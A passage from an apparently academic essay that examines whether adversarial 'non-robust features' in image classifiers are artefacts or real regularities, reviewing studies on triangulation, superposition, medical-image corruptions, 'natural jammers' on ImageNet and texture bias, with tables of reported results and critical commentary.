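So far, a pattern has counted as an artefact because of its cause. Engineers often use the word more narrowly, for a pattern that processing introduces and nobody wants. On that definition, the same pattern can be an artefact for one purpose but not another.

Suppose a program uses a Fourier series to analyse the electrical signal from a heart. The overshoot may help a doctor who wants to know the rhythm, because it emphasises the boundaries between phases of the heartbeat. But an engineer who needs the voltage to calibrate a pacemaker could make a serious mistake by reading it off the overshoot. Buckner's preprint also discusses the lens flares in J. J. Abrams's first *Star Trek* film. Buckner does not count them as artefacts, because Abrams included them deliberately, to suggest a dazzlingly bright future.

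It would be clearer to separate the two definitions, because what caused a pattern does not depend on anyone's purposes, but whether to use it does.

The causal definition, however, is too broad. Seeing colour also depends on an interaction between light and a processing system, so the extra colours a bird sees would count as artefacts, just as lens flare does. Buckner concedes that the bird example blurs the distinction. One difference is that the feathers reflect different mixtures of light, which a spectrometer can measure even though it works nothing like an eye. No other instrument would detect a ring of light in the scene where the flare appears. This suggests checking whether instruments of very different designs detect the same feature.

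### Three remedies and a test by intervention

One of the three remedies in the journal version is to look for agreement between methods, which Buckner calls triangulation, a term he takes from sociology. Sociologists have no fully trustworthy method of asking people questions, so they ask the same question in several ways and trust an answer more if it recurs. Similarly, researchers could train many kinds of network on the same data and look for features that recur. But they will not know which aspects of the networks to vary until they know which design choices produce which features.

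He also wants a taxonomy of non-robust features, with an account of which images, architectures and training settings produce each kind. The checkerboards are his model for this. If researchers knew where a kind of feature came from, they could decide whether to remove it or use it.

His other remedy is to judge explanations on several scales: how easily people grasp them, how precise they are, how factually accurate they are, how little they depend on background conditions, and how well they fit with established theory. An explanation based on a feature that nobody can grasp may still do well on the other scales, and scientists could decide for each application whether that is good enough.

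The preprint also proposes an intervention test, in which changing a real feature should change other things in the world. Treating Buckner's migraine would not have changed the forest. But if chemists could produce the protein fold they wanted by manipulating an interaction fingerprint, that would be strong evidence that the fingerprint is more than an artefact. Buckner acknowledges that the test may be too strict for some sciences. It is also hard to apply to photographs, since editing a photograph of a cat does not change the cat, whether the edited feature is visible or not.

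### Ensembles and containments

The taxonomy already had a starting point in one of the *Distill* comments. Goh looked for useful non-robust features in linear classifiers, where he could calculate robustness exactly. A linear feature is a weighted sum of pixel values, rescaled to have a variance of 1. Its average agreement with the label under attack is

E[ y · f(x) ] − ε · (reach / spread)

where ε is the size limit on the perturbation, "reach" is the furthest that a perturbation of size 1 can move the weighted sum, and "spread" is the sum's standard deviation across ordinary images. A feature is therefore fragile if an attacker can move it a long way compared with how much it varies anyway.

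Goh split the images of trucks and frogs in CIFAR-10 into their main directions of variation and plotted the usefulness and robustness of each. Directions made of fine detail were less useful and less robust than coarse ones, and no single direction stood out as both useful and non-robust. He then showed two ways to combine directions into such a feature.

The first is an *ensemble*, which adds up many weak and fragile features that are largely uncorrelated. As an invented example, suppose 100 features each have an agreement of 0.1 with the label and are otherwise independent noise. In the sum, the label's contributions add up to 10 while much of the noise cancels out. After rescaling, the sum has an agreement of 0.71. If an attacker can shift each feature by 0.2 against the label, the sum moves by 20 and its agreement becomes −0.71.

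The second is a *containment*, which mixes a useful robust feature with a useless fragile one. (Goh also writes of "cross contamination".) Let r be a feature that always equals the label, +1 or −1, and let n be independent noise with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Their rescaled sum is f = (r + n)/√2, and its usefulness is

E[ y · f ] = (1 + 0)/√2 ≈ 0.71

Now suppose that an attacker cannot change r but can shift n by 3 in either direction. The agreement under attack is

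(1 − 3)/√2 ≈ −1.41

The ensemble and the containment are equally useful, and both change sign under attack, so Ilyas and colleagues' definitions count both as useful non-robust features. But only the ensemble has fragile parts that help predict the label. Goh thought the ensemble was closer to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind, and that the containment revealed a flaw in their definition.

Buckner suggests that a mature science might keep ensembles, which he describes as useful and robust. Goh's ensembles, however, are useful but non-robust. There is still a case for keeping them because they carry information, but a classifier that relies on them remains vulnerable to adversarial perturbations.

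Containments seem to Buckner to be gerrymandered in the same way as "grue". He points out that another feature, at least as useful and more reliable, can always replace them, as r can in the example. This makes containments easier to deal with than "grue", which fits all the evidence before t as well as "green" does. An ordinary held-out test would favour r, because r is right about every ordinary photograph, while the sign of f is right about 84 per cent of the time if the noise follows a bell curve. Buckner also says that containments may count as unwanted artefacts, but only the purpose-based sense of the word can apply, since Goh made them by arithmetic and did not trace them to any network's processing.

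The example also shows why, as Engstrom and colleagues replied, containments cannot explain the fixed-target result. Let +1 stand for "cat" and −1 for "deer". To make a network classify a cat as a deer, the attacker lowers n by 3 and leaves r unchanged. The stored image then has r = +1, n close to −3, and the label −1. For a deer relabelled "cat", all the signs are reversed.

A new network trained on these images can learn to associate r with the opposite label, which fits every stored label but gets every ordinary photograph wrong. It can also learn to rely on n, which fits nearly every stored label but is unrelated to the labels of ordinary photographs, so it gets half of them right. No mixture of the two does better than guessing. With an ensemble, by contrast, the attack pushes each weak feature towards the value that is actually associated with "deer", and a network that learns those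 features will do better than guessing on ordinary photographs, as the fixed-target network did.

The reply assumes that the new network can use r and n separately. A network that could only use their sum would fit about 98 per cent of the stored labels and still classify 84 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly. The assumption is reasonable because r is a robust feature that predicts the label by itself, and the control experiment with perturbations from a robust network showed that networks readily learn visible features from relabelled images. Containments may still account for some adversarial examples, and Goh noted that nobody had a concise definition that separated them from ensembles.

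### Features entangled with visible ones

Non-robust features can also be divided by how they relate to the visible object. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, suggested that some respond to accidents of the dataset unrelated to the object, while others respond to small parts of a visible pattern, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. They call the second kind entangled with robust features. An entangled feature would be a detail of something people can clearly see, rather than an artefact or an alien regularity.

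To test for entanglement, they trained networks on relabelled images, so that the networks should have learned mainly non-robust features. They then tested these networks on images rebuilt from an adversarially trained network, in which only robust features should be useful. If the two kinds of feature had nothing to do with each other, the networks should have done no better than guessing. These are the CIFAR-10 results, where the limit is the size of perturbation that the adversarially trained network had learned to resist:

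| Training set | Ordinary test images | Rebuilt, limit 1/16 | Rebuilt, limit 1/4 | Rebuilt, limit 1/2 | Rebuilt, limit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random targets | 46.8% | 23.3% | 22.1% | 23.4% | 21.4% |
| Fixed targets | 21.9% | 11.1% | 12.8% | 14.3% | 13.2% |
| Guessing | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The random-target figures are about twice chance, but robust features may have leaked into that training set. The fixed-target figures are only one to four points above chance. Springer and colleagues treat them as a lower bound, because the visible features in that set point to the wrong label and should lower accuracy to below 10 per cent. On a dataset with nine animal classes, the fixed-target network scored between 21.8 and 24.4 per cent on the same four kinds of rebuilt image. Springer and colleagues compare this with a chance rate of 11.1 per cent, which assumes that the classes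 are equally large.

Crawford and colleagues concluded that the rebuilt images still contain non-robust features. If they are right, a network could classify those images better than chance even without any entanglement. The idea is plausible, but this evidence for it is fairly weak.

If entangled features exist, Buckner's taxonomy needs a correction. He equates robust features with those people can make sense of, and non-robust features with those they cannot. Anyone can see a cat's whiskers, but they cover so few pixels that a small perturbation might disguise them, so they may be non-robust even though people understand them.

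### Other ways of learning from the same images

Li and colleagues ran what amounts to a triangulation test. Ilyas and colleagues had compared networks with different architectures, but all of them learned from labelled images, which is known as supervised learning. Li and colleagues added three methods that learn from images without labels:

- In contrastive learning, a program makes two altered versions of each image, for example by cropping it and changing its colours, and trains the network to describe both in a similar way.
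- In masked image modelling, the program hides patches of the image and trains the network to fill them in.
- In diffusion modelling, the program adds noise to the image and trains the network to remove it.

They applied each method to a robust and a non-robust version of CIFAR-10, made by rebuilding the images from an adversarially trained network and a standard one, respectively. They then trained a linear classifier, with labels, on each resulting network's internal representation of the images and tested it on ordinary photographs. To make the methods comparable, they divided each accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached when trained on the original images. A feature set's score is its lowest result across the four methods.

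The robust set scored 0.791 and the non-robust set 0.307. With supervised learning alone, the results of Ilyas and colleagues correspond to 0.854 and 0.823, which is hardly any difference. The gap was even wider on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection with 200 classes. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning and are not really useful. (A score of 0.307 is still more than nothing. If a method gets at least 70 per cent of test images right after training on the originals, guessing would score between 0.1 and 0.15.)

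The low scores may instead reflect what these methods are trained to preserve. The visible content of images in the non-robust set is unrelated to their labels, and training without labels favours that content over a faint pattern on top of it. Contrastive learning changes the colours, diffusion modelling adds heavy noise, and filling in patches mostly rewards getting the large shapes right. The scores show that these methods did not pick up the patterns, but this does not make the patterns artefacts, just as some colours in a bird's plumage are real even though people cannot see them.

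Another possible explanation is that the patterns came from a supervised network and so suited supervised learning. An appendix to the same paper helps here. Li and colleagues also extracted non-robust features from networks trained with each of the other methods, starting from random noise so that the images showed nothing recognisable. They then trained new networks on the results, with these accuracies on CIFAR-10:

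| Source of the patterns | Supervised learner | Contrastive learner | Masked-image learner | Diffusion learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive network | 18.71% | 60.02% | 10.09% | 13.66% |
| Masked-image network | 12.02% | 21.65% | 22.19% | 15.47% |
| Diffusion network | 14.07% | 14.11% | 18.07% | 31.08% |

In every row, the method that produced the patterns learned most from them. The patterns therefore fail to transfer to other methods whichever method produced them, supervised training included, as we would expect if each training method created its own artefacts.

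But the table also contains evidence against calling the patterns unreal. A contrastive network trained on images that look like noise classified 60 per cent of test images correctly, so the patterns must carry information about the classes. Photographs may contain many faint regularities, and each method may pick up different ones. The experiment doesn't show whether the patterns are regularities of this kind or artefacts of training.

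The transfer results support Buckner's warning about not knowing what to vary. Perturbations computed on one supervised network transferred well to supervised networks with other architectures, but poorly to networks trained by another method, even one with the same architecture. Someone who varied only the architecture would have found agreement and missed the effect of the training method.

The methods aren't sharply separated, however. When Li and colleagues attacked a classifier through the contrastive training objective, its accuracy fell only from 78.51 to 70.31 per cent. It fell to 33.20 per cent when they reduced that objective to its simplest part, and to 0.78 per cent when they attacked through the supervised objective.

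Robust features do better at triangulation, at least when the robustness is slight. Springer and colleagues tested a standard network on images rebuilt from other networks, to see how far it used the same features. It classified 58.3 per cent correctly when the images came from another standard network, 79.9 per cent when they came from a network trained to resist perturbations of size 1/16, and 56.3 per cent when that size was 1. They suggest that heavier adversarial training makes a network ignore some features that others rely on.

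### Packing many concepts into few dimensions

A theory of where non-robust features come from would make it easier to sort features into kinds and to compare networks. One candidate explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so their representations overlap.

A layer with 20 units describes an image with 20 numbers, which define a point in 20-dimensional space. Networks often represent a concept such as fur or wheels as a direction in that space. At most 20 directions can all be at right angles to one another, but because most concepts are absent from most images, a network can use many more directions that overlap slightly. This overlap causes interference, where activating one concept slightly activates others whose directions overlap with it.

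Suppose, with invented numbers, that the direction for "cat" overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 unrelated directions. An ordinary image fully activates two or three of these, which adds 0.2 or 0.3 to the cat score, and the network can learn to ignore amounts that small. An attacker who activates all 50 to only 0.2 adds 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1, as much as a real cat would. The false cat score is then an artefact in the causal sense, because it comes from the way the network stores concepts.

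Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this first in toy models, which are networks small enough to measure exactly. Each network had to compress 100 numbers into 20 and then restore them. Networks packed more inputs into each dimension when the inputs were more often zero, so Gorton and Lewis could control superposition by changing the data. Across 30 networks trained this way, vulnerability to attack generally rose with superposition, although it dipped where networks arranged their inputs in pairs of opposite directions. The effect also ran the other way in these toy models, since adversarial training reduced superposition.

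The evidence from a real network is less direct. Nobody can set the amount of superposition in a full-sized network, so Gorton and Lewis could only test whether adversarial training reduces it, and they could measure it only by proxy. They used versions of ResNet-18, an image classifier, that other researchers had trained to resist attacks of various sizes. They fitted sparse autoencoders to each version. These are networks trained to reconstruct a layer's activity using only a few of their many units at a time. The more robust the classifier, the more accurately the autoencoder reconstructed its activity with the same number of active units. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they can think of no other explanation. But adversarial training also changes which information a network keeps, and that might make its activity easier to reconstruct without reducing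 superposition.

They also found that attacked images activated more of the autoencoder's units, as the theory predicts. In the last layer, the average rose from 126 units to 351 for an attack made in many small steps, but only to 128 for a single-step attack. They conclude that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples, but say they cannot measure how much it contributes.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposed that adversarial training reduces superposition because it makes networks drop their non-robust features, which leaves fewer to pack. In the same kind of toy model, he multiplied 30 of the 100 inputs by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2, and called the small ones non-robust. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly those 70 inputs at all four levels of sparsity he tried, while standard training dropped none at two of those levels.

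The set-up nearly guarantees this result. At the highest level of sparsity, about three of the large inputs are active at a time, each with a value near 5.7, so the whole input has a typical length of 9 or 10. The attack can be a tenth of that length, which is almost five times the largest value a small input can take, so a network can hardly do better than ignore the small inputs. The task also has no labels, so the small inputs are not useful in the sense that Ilyas and colleagues defined. Elimadi calls his set-up an approximation and says that the next step is to test real networks.

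Stevinson and colleagues used superposition to predict what individual attacks would look like. In their toy task, the inputs are pieces of evidence for several classes, and the correct label is the class with the most total evidence. Because they set this rule, they could check whether a perturbation had changed the correct answer or only the network's answer. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. When it had fewer, attacks succeeded, and the perturbations closely matched the ones they had calculated from the overlaps between classes, with a similarity between 0.92 and 0.97 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and random directions score about 0.

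They then inserted a narrow layer into vision transformers, a common type of image network, and trained the networks on real photographs. An attack that makes a network classify a truck as a car also changes the scores for ships and horses, and the overlaps between classes should predict these side effects. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. The two-dimensional network also classified poorly, with an accuracy of 58.7 per cent against 89.3. In networks without a narrow layer, heavy weight decay (a routine technique that keeps a network's weights small) raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

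Superposition shapes attacks on real image networks when something compresses their internal representation, but explains much less otherwise. Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

The toy models also show why attacks might transfer between networks. When the inputs varied independently, each training run arranged the classes differently, and only 5 per cent of attacks on one network worked on another. When the inputs were correlated in pairs, 33 per cent worked. When correlations linked all the classes in a ring, every network learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98 per cent worked.

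This weakens triangulation as a test for artefacts. Gorton and Lewis suggest that networks can learn from relabelled images because the perturbations contain interfering traces of useful concepts. They did not test this, but if it is right, and if networks trained on the same photographs pack their concepts in similar ways, then a second network could learn from traces created by the way the first one packed its concepts. The faint patterns would then be artefacts, even though they transfer between architectures. We would therefore expect networks trained on the same photographs to agree whether they had found a real regularity or shared an artefact.

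## Imperceptible features when the images change

Besides comparing networks, researchers can test a faint pattern by changing the images and checking whether the pattern still predicts the label. Two studies from 2026 did this. One used medical images with simulated faults such as blur and poor contrast, and the other started from ordinary photographs that standard networks misclassify.

### Relabelled medical images

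Mouton and colleagues, in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the random-target experiment on five medical datasets from MedMNIST, a family of standard small-image datasets. The five contain microscope images of bowel tissue, chest X-rays, retinal scans, abdominal CT slices, and breast ultrasounds.

They relabelled only the training images that the first network had classified correctly, and their perturbations changed no pixel value by more than 4/255. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a network's accuracies on each class, so that a network could not score higher just by favouring a common class. On PathMNIST, the bowel-tissue collection, the network trained on relabelled images scored 59.24 per cent, compared with about 11 for guessing among the nine classes. On PneumoniaMNIST, where the task is to decide whether an X-ray shows pneumonia,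 it scored 81.62 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing. Accuracy was also above chance on the other three collections.

Mouton and colleagues used only random targets, so part of the 59.24 per cent may come from robust features that leaked into the training set. Their claim that these scores come from non-robust features alone is therefore too strong.

To find out what happens when a network relies less on non-robust features, Mouton and colleagues also trained networks adversarially, with the penalty

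−log p + 5D

where the first term is the usual cross-entropy penalty and D measures how much the network's predicted probabilities change when an attacker perturbs the image. These networks scored between 2 and 12 points lower than standard ones on ordinary test images. Under a strong attack they still scored between 57 and 74 per cent, while the standard networks and those trained on relabelled images fell to almost zero.

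The next test used MedMNIST-C, for which Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2024), in *MedMNIST-C*, made altered copies of the test images. They gave each collection the faults that its equipment tends to produce, at five levels of severity. The tissue images get blur, heavy compression, changes in brightness, contrast and colour saturation, and simulated air bubbles and deposits of stain. The retinal scans (OctMNIST) get blur, compression, low contrast and speckle noise. Averaged over all these corruptions, the order of the networks reversed:

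| Training and test images | PathMNIST | OctMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, ordinary images | 88.55% | 82.90% |
| Adversarial, ordinary images | 76.08% | 72.60% |
| Standard, corrupted images | 24.89% | 27.72% |
| Adversarial, corrupted images | 45.78% | 60.90% |
| Guessing | 11.1% | 25% |

On corrupted retinal scans, the standard network lost 55 points and did little better than guessing, while the adversarially trained network lost about 12. Adversarial training gave the best results under corruption in four of the five collections, and the networks trained on relabelled images fell to just above chance in those four.

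PneumoniaMNIST was the exception. The adversarially trained network did not perform best on it, and the network trained on relabelled X-rays still performed well on corrupted ones. An attacker could reduce that network's accuracy to zero with changes nobody would notice, but noise, blur and changes of contrast lowered it much less.

### Attacks, corruptions and new sources

The PneumoniaMNIST result is consistent with the definition of a non-robust feature, which concerns only the worst change an attacker could make within a small limit. A corruption can be much larger than that limit, but it isn't chosen to exploit the network's weaknesses. So a feature can fail under one kind of change and survive the other.

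Suppose that images of healthy tissue have an average brightness of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, that images of diseased tissue average 0.4, and that a network separates them at 0.5. An attacker who can change each pixel value by up to 4/255 moves the average by at most 0.016, so average brightness is a robust feature. But a brighter lamp in the microscope might multiply every value by 1.3. Images of diseased tissue would then average 0.52, and the network would classify them as healthy.

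Suppose that, in certain pairs of neighbouring pixels, the left pixel is on average 0.01 brighter than the right in healthy tissue and 0.01 darker in diseased tissue. An attacker can change the difference by 0.03, which is enough to reverse it, so this feature is non-robust. The brighter lamp increases the difference to 0.013 without reversing it, but a slight blur would nearly eliminate it.

Features that survive other changes to an image may still fail when the images come from a new source. A large metal marker that one hospital's staff place on their X-rays is easy to recognise after a small attack or a moderate blur, but it may not help a network predict anything about patients at a hospital whose staff use a different marker.

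Gilmer et al. (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argued that errors on adversarial examples and errors on randomly corrupted images are manifestations of the same phenomenon, so improving robustness to one should improve robustness to the other.

Random noise and deliberate attacks are linked because the success of both depends on how far an image is from the boundary between two classes. If the boundary is flat near an image, and someone adds independent bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each of its 3,072 pixel values, only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across. That part also has a standard deviation of 0.1, so if 1 per cent of noisy copies cross, the boundary must be 2.33 standard deviations away, or 0.23. The noise as a whole typically has a length of 0.1 × √3,072, or about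 5.5. An attacker who knows the right direction therefore needs a change only about a twenty-fourth as long. Moving the boundary further from the image protects it against both the noise and the attack.

This explains why adversarial training often helps with noise. But adversarial training doesn't guarantee robustness to a change in brightness, which moves every image in a particular direction, possibly far. The medical results are consistent with this, since adversarial training usually but not always helped with corruptions.

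It is also not certain that non-robust features caused the standard networks' failures. Adversarial training makes a network's answers more stable in general, which might help with blurred images whatever features the network uses. Di Salvo and colleagues found that other choices, such as architecture, matter a great deal. Averaged over twelve medical collections, a standard ResNet-50 fell from 75.4 per cent balanced accuracy on clean images to 56.2 on corrupted ones. A vision transformer fell only from 78.9 to 72.0, and they had not trained either network adversarially.

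They also trained a smaller network on randomly corrupted images. Its score on the corrupted test sets rose by an average of 9.2 points on a 100-point scale of how well a network ranks images of a class above other images. The gain was 4.0 points on kinds of corruption left out of training. Mouton and colleagues used one convolutional design and did not train on the corruptions, and they acknowledge that doing so might narrow the gap between their networks. Their images were also only 32 by 32 pixels, too small to show much of the detail that a pathologist or radiologist relies on.

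Their other main limitation is that all the corruptions were artificial. PathMNIST's ordinary test images do not make up for this by testing a new hospital, although *MedMNIST v2*, which describes the collections, reports that they come "from a different clinical center". According to the original record of the images, *100,000 histological images of human colorectal cancer and healthy tissue* (2018), the training slides came from a tissue bank in Heidelberg and a hospital archive in Mannheim. The test slides came from 50 other patients, but all from the same Heidelberg tissue bank. The 59.24 per cent is therefore evidence that the features carry over to new patients, but not to a new hospital.

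Even that success may depend little on the tissue's structure. In *NCT-CRC-HE*, Ignatov and Malivenko (2024) gave a simple classifier only the average red, green and blue values from the full-sized version of each image. It reached a balanced accuracy of 50.5 per cent on the test images, not far below 59.24 per cent. They also found that the degree of JPEG compression differed between tissue types, with images of fat among the most heavily compressed.

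Some of the colour differences are real, since fat looks pale under any microscope. Others may come from staining and image processing. Rodrigues, Serrano and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantifying Color and Distortion Biases in the NCT-CRC-HE-100K Histopathology Dataset* that none of the stain-standardising methods they tried removed the differences completely. An attacker limited to 4/255 can hardly change an image's average colour, so colour is a robust feature that could have leaked into the relabelled PathMNIST images. Corruptions that change brightness and saturation would also reduce the accuracy of a network that relied on colour. Part of the standard network's fall to 24.89 per cent may therefore come from its reliance on colour, which is plainly visible.

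These results fit Thorn and Schurz's definition of projectibility well, because it makes projectibility relative to a situation. The features that networks learned from the relabelled tissue images can be projected with moderate accuracy to further patients from the same tissue bank. They mostly cannot be projected to corrupted images, and these experiments don't show how they would do in another hospital. The label "non-robust" doesn't settle whether the features can be projected in any of these three cases, because it describes how they behave under attack.

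### Photographs that one network gets wrong

A useful feature can also mislead a network when the images have not changed. Suppose a feature and the label are each always +1 or −1, and their product averages 0.3. The feature points to the wrong class on 35 per cent of images, and a network that gives it too much weight will misclassify some of them.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, looked for such cases among unmodified photographs. They used the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, and compared two versions of the ResNet-50 network, one with standard and one with adversarial training. They sorted the photographs into four groups according to which network was right:

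| | Adversarially trained network right | Adversarially trained network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network right | 33,071 ("common") | 5,002 ("spurious") |
| Standard network wrong | 2,140 ("jammed") | 9,787 ("uninformative") |

The names "spurious" and "jammed" imply an explanation that the counts alone do not support. Zhang and colleagues think the standard network classifies the spurious group correctly because of non-robust features, and misclassifies the jammed group because such features outweigh the visible evidence. They ran three tests of this explanation on the standard network.

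The filtering test split each image into waves of different frequencies, discarded the high frequencies, which carry the fine detail, and recombined the rest. With a moderate filter, the standard network labelled 31.8 per cent of the jammed photographs correctly and kept 85.1 per cent of its correct answers in the common group. With a stronger filter, its accuracy on the spurious group fell from 100 to 23.7 per cent.

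The cropping test cut away the edges of each photograph and enlarged the middle to the original size. The more was cut, the better the standard network did on the jammed group and the worse it did on the spurious one. Some jammed photographs also recovered when only a 2 per cent border was painted over, which leaves the rest of the picture unchanged.

For the grafting test, Zhang and colleagues combined the fine detail of a jammed photograph with the coarse content of a photograph from the common group. If the fine detail were misleading by itself, the network should often give the hybrid the same wrong label as the jammed photograph. It did so in only 0.17 per cent of random pairs. They concluded that fine detail misleads the network only when it lines up with the coarse shapes of its own photograph, and they call this spectral-spatial locking.

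The way they formed the groups makes the first two results hard to interpret. The standard network's accuracy starts at zero on jammed photographs, by definition, and at 100 per cent on spurious ones, so altering the photographs can only raise the first figure and lower the second. Filtering also didn't improve the network overall, since it corrected the network's answers on about 680 jammed photographs but spoiled them on about 4,900 common ones.

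The grafting test doesn't have this problem, but it lacks a comparison with correctly classified photographs. Fine detail from those photographs might fail just as often to carry its label to a new picture. If so, the result would show only that coarse content usually dominates in a hybrid, and nothing specific to jammed photographs.

Zhang and colleagues also found that membership of the jammed group is unstable. They cropped every photograph by 2 per cent and sorted the collection again. In a run that tracked individual photographs, 738 of the 2,140 in the group left it and 873 others joined. They call this a paradox, in which small changes easily break each case of jamming but the total stays about the same.

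### How often any two networks disagree

A less surprising explanation is that many photographs are borderline, and any two networks will disagree about some of them. In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) compared two standard ResNet-50s that differed only in their random starting weights. Exactly one of them was right on 8.5 per cent of ImageNet photographs. The two were about equally accurate, so each was right where the other was wrong on a little over 4 per cent, which is close to the jammed group's 4.28 per cent.

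The whole four-way division follows the same pattern. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, only one of the two networks is right on 14.3 per cent of photographs. The standard network is 5.7 points more accurate, so it must be the only one that is right on at least 5.7 per cent of photographs. The remaining 8.6 per cent is split evenly between the two networks, which is almost exactly what two standard networks produce.

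For the smaller ResNet-18, ordinary disagreement is even larger than the jammed group. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, trained this network twice in the standard way, and the second version got 6.44 per cent of the photographs wrong that the first had got right. In the corresponding comparison with an adversarially trained ResNet-18, Zhang and colleagues counted 4.90 per cent as jammed. (An adversarially trained network is less accurate, so it has fewer chances to be right where a standard one is wrong.)

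Some evidence also suggests that these disagreements concern borderline images. Yan and colleagues found that the second network's new failures tended to be on photographs whose labels were uncertain according to a group of networks, though this measure did not separate them cleanly from the rest. In a similar comparison, *ELODI* (2022) reported that the class the second network wrongly chose also ranked high in the first network's output. A small crop or a little blur could easily tip such images either way. As some tipped into the jammed group and others out of it, the total would stay roughly constant.

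Zhang and colleagues did not control for this. They repeated their count with 17 adversarially trained networks and found that the jammed share stayed between 3.1 and 5.3 per cent, but they always compared a standard network with an adversarially trained one. A control would compare two standard networks. If the photographs that only the second standard network gets right recover just as often after filtering and cropping, then the effect is not due to adversarial training.

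Such a result would not rule out jamming. Two standard networks might disagree because each relies on slightly different faint patterns, which mislead it on different photographs. Zhang and colleagues' comparison across architectures fits this explanation. For pairs of architectures, they divided the number of photographs jammed for both by the number jammed for at least one, and the result was usually below 0.15. They concluded that jamming depends on the network as well as the photograph.

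Whichever explanation is right, the jammed photographs provide no regularity to project. With 1,000 classes, a hybrid would match a randomly chosen label 0.1 per cent of the time, so an effect that carries over in 0.17 per cent of pairs almost never recurs. The faint patterns in the relabelled datasets, by contrast, worked across thousands of new images. A jammed photograph is better understood as an exception of the kind any imperfect regularity has, and its fine detail gives no reason to expect the same mistake on the next photograph.

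## Texture against shape

Texture is the pattern that repeats across a surface, such as fur, brickwork or wrinkled grey skin. It is easier to judge than faint pixel patterns that nobody can see, partly because people can see texture and describe it. They rely on it very little when they name an object, but many image classifiers rely on it heavily.

Researchers used to assume that networks combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. Two years before the review of shortcuts, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested that assumption by making pictures in which shape and texture point to different objects. (A CNN is a convolutional neural network.)

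### A cat with elephant skin

The test uses style transfer, in which a program redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another. Geirhos and colleagues collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car and elephant, and 48 pictures of textures, three per category. An animal's texture was usually a close-up of its skin or fur, and the texture for "bottle" was a picture full of bottles. The researchers kept only pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly.

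They then combined objects with textures to make 1,280 images, five for each pairing of categories. They excluded 80 from scoring because the shape and texture came from the same category.

Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They were asked for their subjective impression and told "There is no right or wrong answer". The networks classified the same images. The whole study had 97 participants in nine experiments.

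An answer counts as a shape decision if it names the category of the object, and as a texture decision if it names the category of the surface. The score, known as shape bias, is

shape decisions / (shape decisions + texture decisions)

The score excludes answers that name neither category. People scored 95.9 per cent, ResNet-50 scored 22.1 per cent, and the other three networks scored between 17.2 and 42.9 per cent. When ResNet-50 classified an image of a cat with elephant skin, its top three answers were Indian elephant, indri (a lemur) and black swan.

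Geirhos and colleagues also told ten other people to ignore the shapes and click on the textures, but these people still showed a substantial shape bias. In another control, the team filled silhouettes with texture instead of using style transfer. The networks' preference for texture was weaker on these images, so its size depends partly on how the images are made.

### Training on stylised images

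If networks use texture because it predicts the label, they should stop using it when it no longer does. Geirhos and colleagues redrew every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which keeps the overall shapes but means that local texture no longer predicts the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these stylised images had a shape bias of 81 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for one trained on the original photographs.

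The shape-based features carried over to ordinary photographs much better than the texture-based ones did to stylised images. Geirhos and colleagues measured top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the true label is among the network's five highest-ranked predictions. The network trained on stylised images scored 82.6 per cent on ordinary photographs, while the one trained on ordinary photographs scored 16.4 per cent on stylised images.

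They also reported that stylised training made networks more robust to distorted images, but the evidence is mixed. On a benchmark of 15 kinds of corruption, the standard network had an error score of 76.7 and the network trained only on stylised images had 77.3. The stylised-only network did better with noise but worse with most kinds of blur. Training on both standard and stylised images lowered the error to 69.3. A strong preference for shape is therefore not enough to make a network robust in general.

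### Recognising objects from small patches

Local detail also predicts the labels of ordinary photographs very well. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built BagNets, networks that process small patches of an image separately and add up the evidence from each. Because the sum doesn't depend on where the patches were, a BagNet has no information about the object's overall shape. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, each about 2 per cent of the picture, it reached a top-5 accuracy of 87.6 per cent.

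Geirhos and colleagues tested BagNets on both kinds of image, training each network on the kind it was tested on:

| Largest patch | Ordinary ImageNet, top-5 | Stylised ImageNet, top-5 |
|---|---|---|
| No such limit (ResNet-50) | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| Guessing | 0.5% | 0.5% |

A network limited to patches of at most 9 by 9 pixels still reaches 70 per cent accuracy on ordinary photographs, so small patches contain a lot of information about the category. Its accuracy falls sharply on stylised images.

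BagNets show only that ordinary networks could work the same way. And a small patch can contain shape as well as texture, since an eye or the tip of a beak fits into 33 by 33 pixels.

### Where the preference comes from

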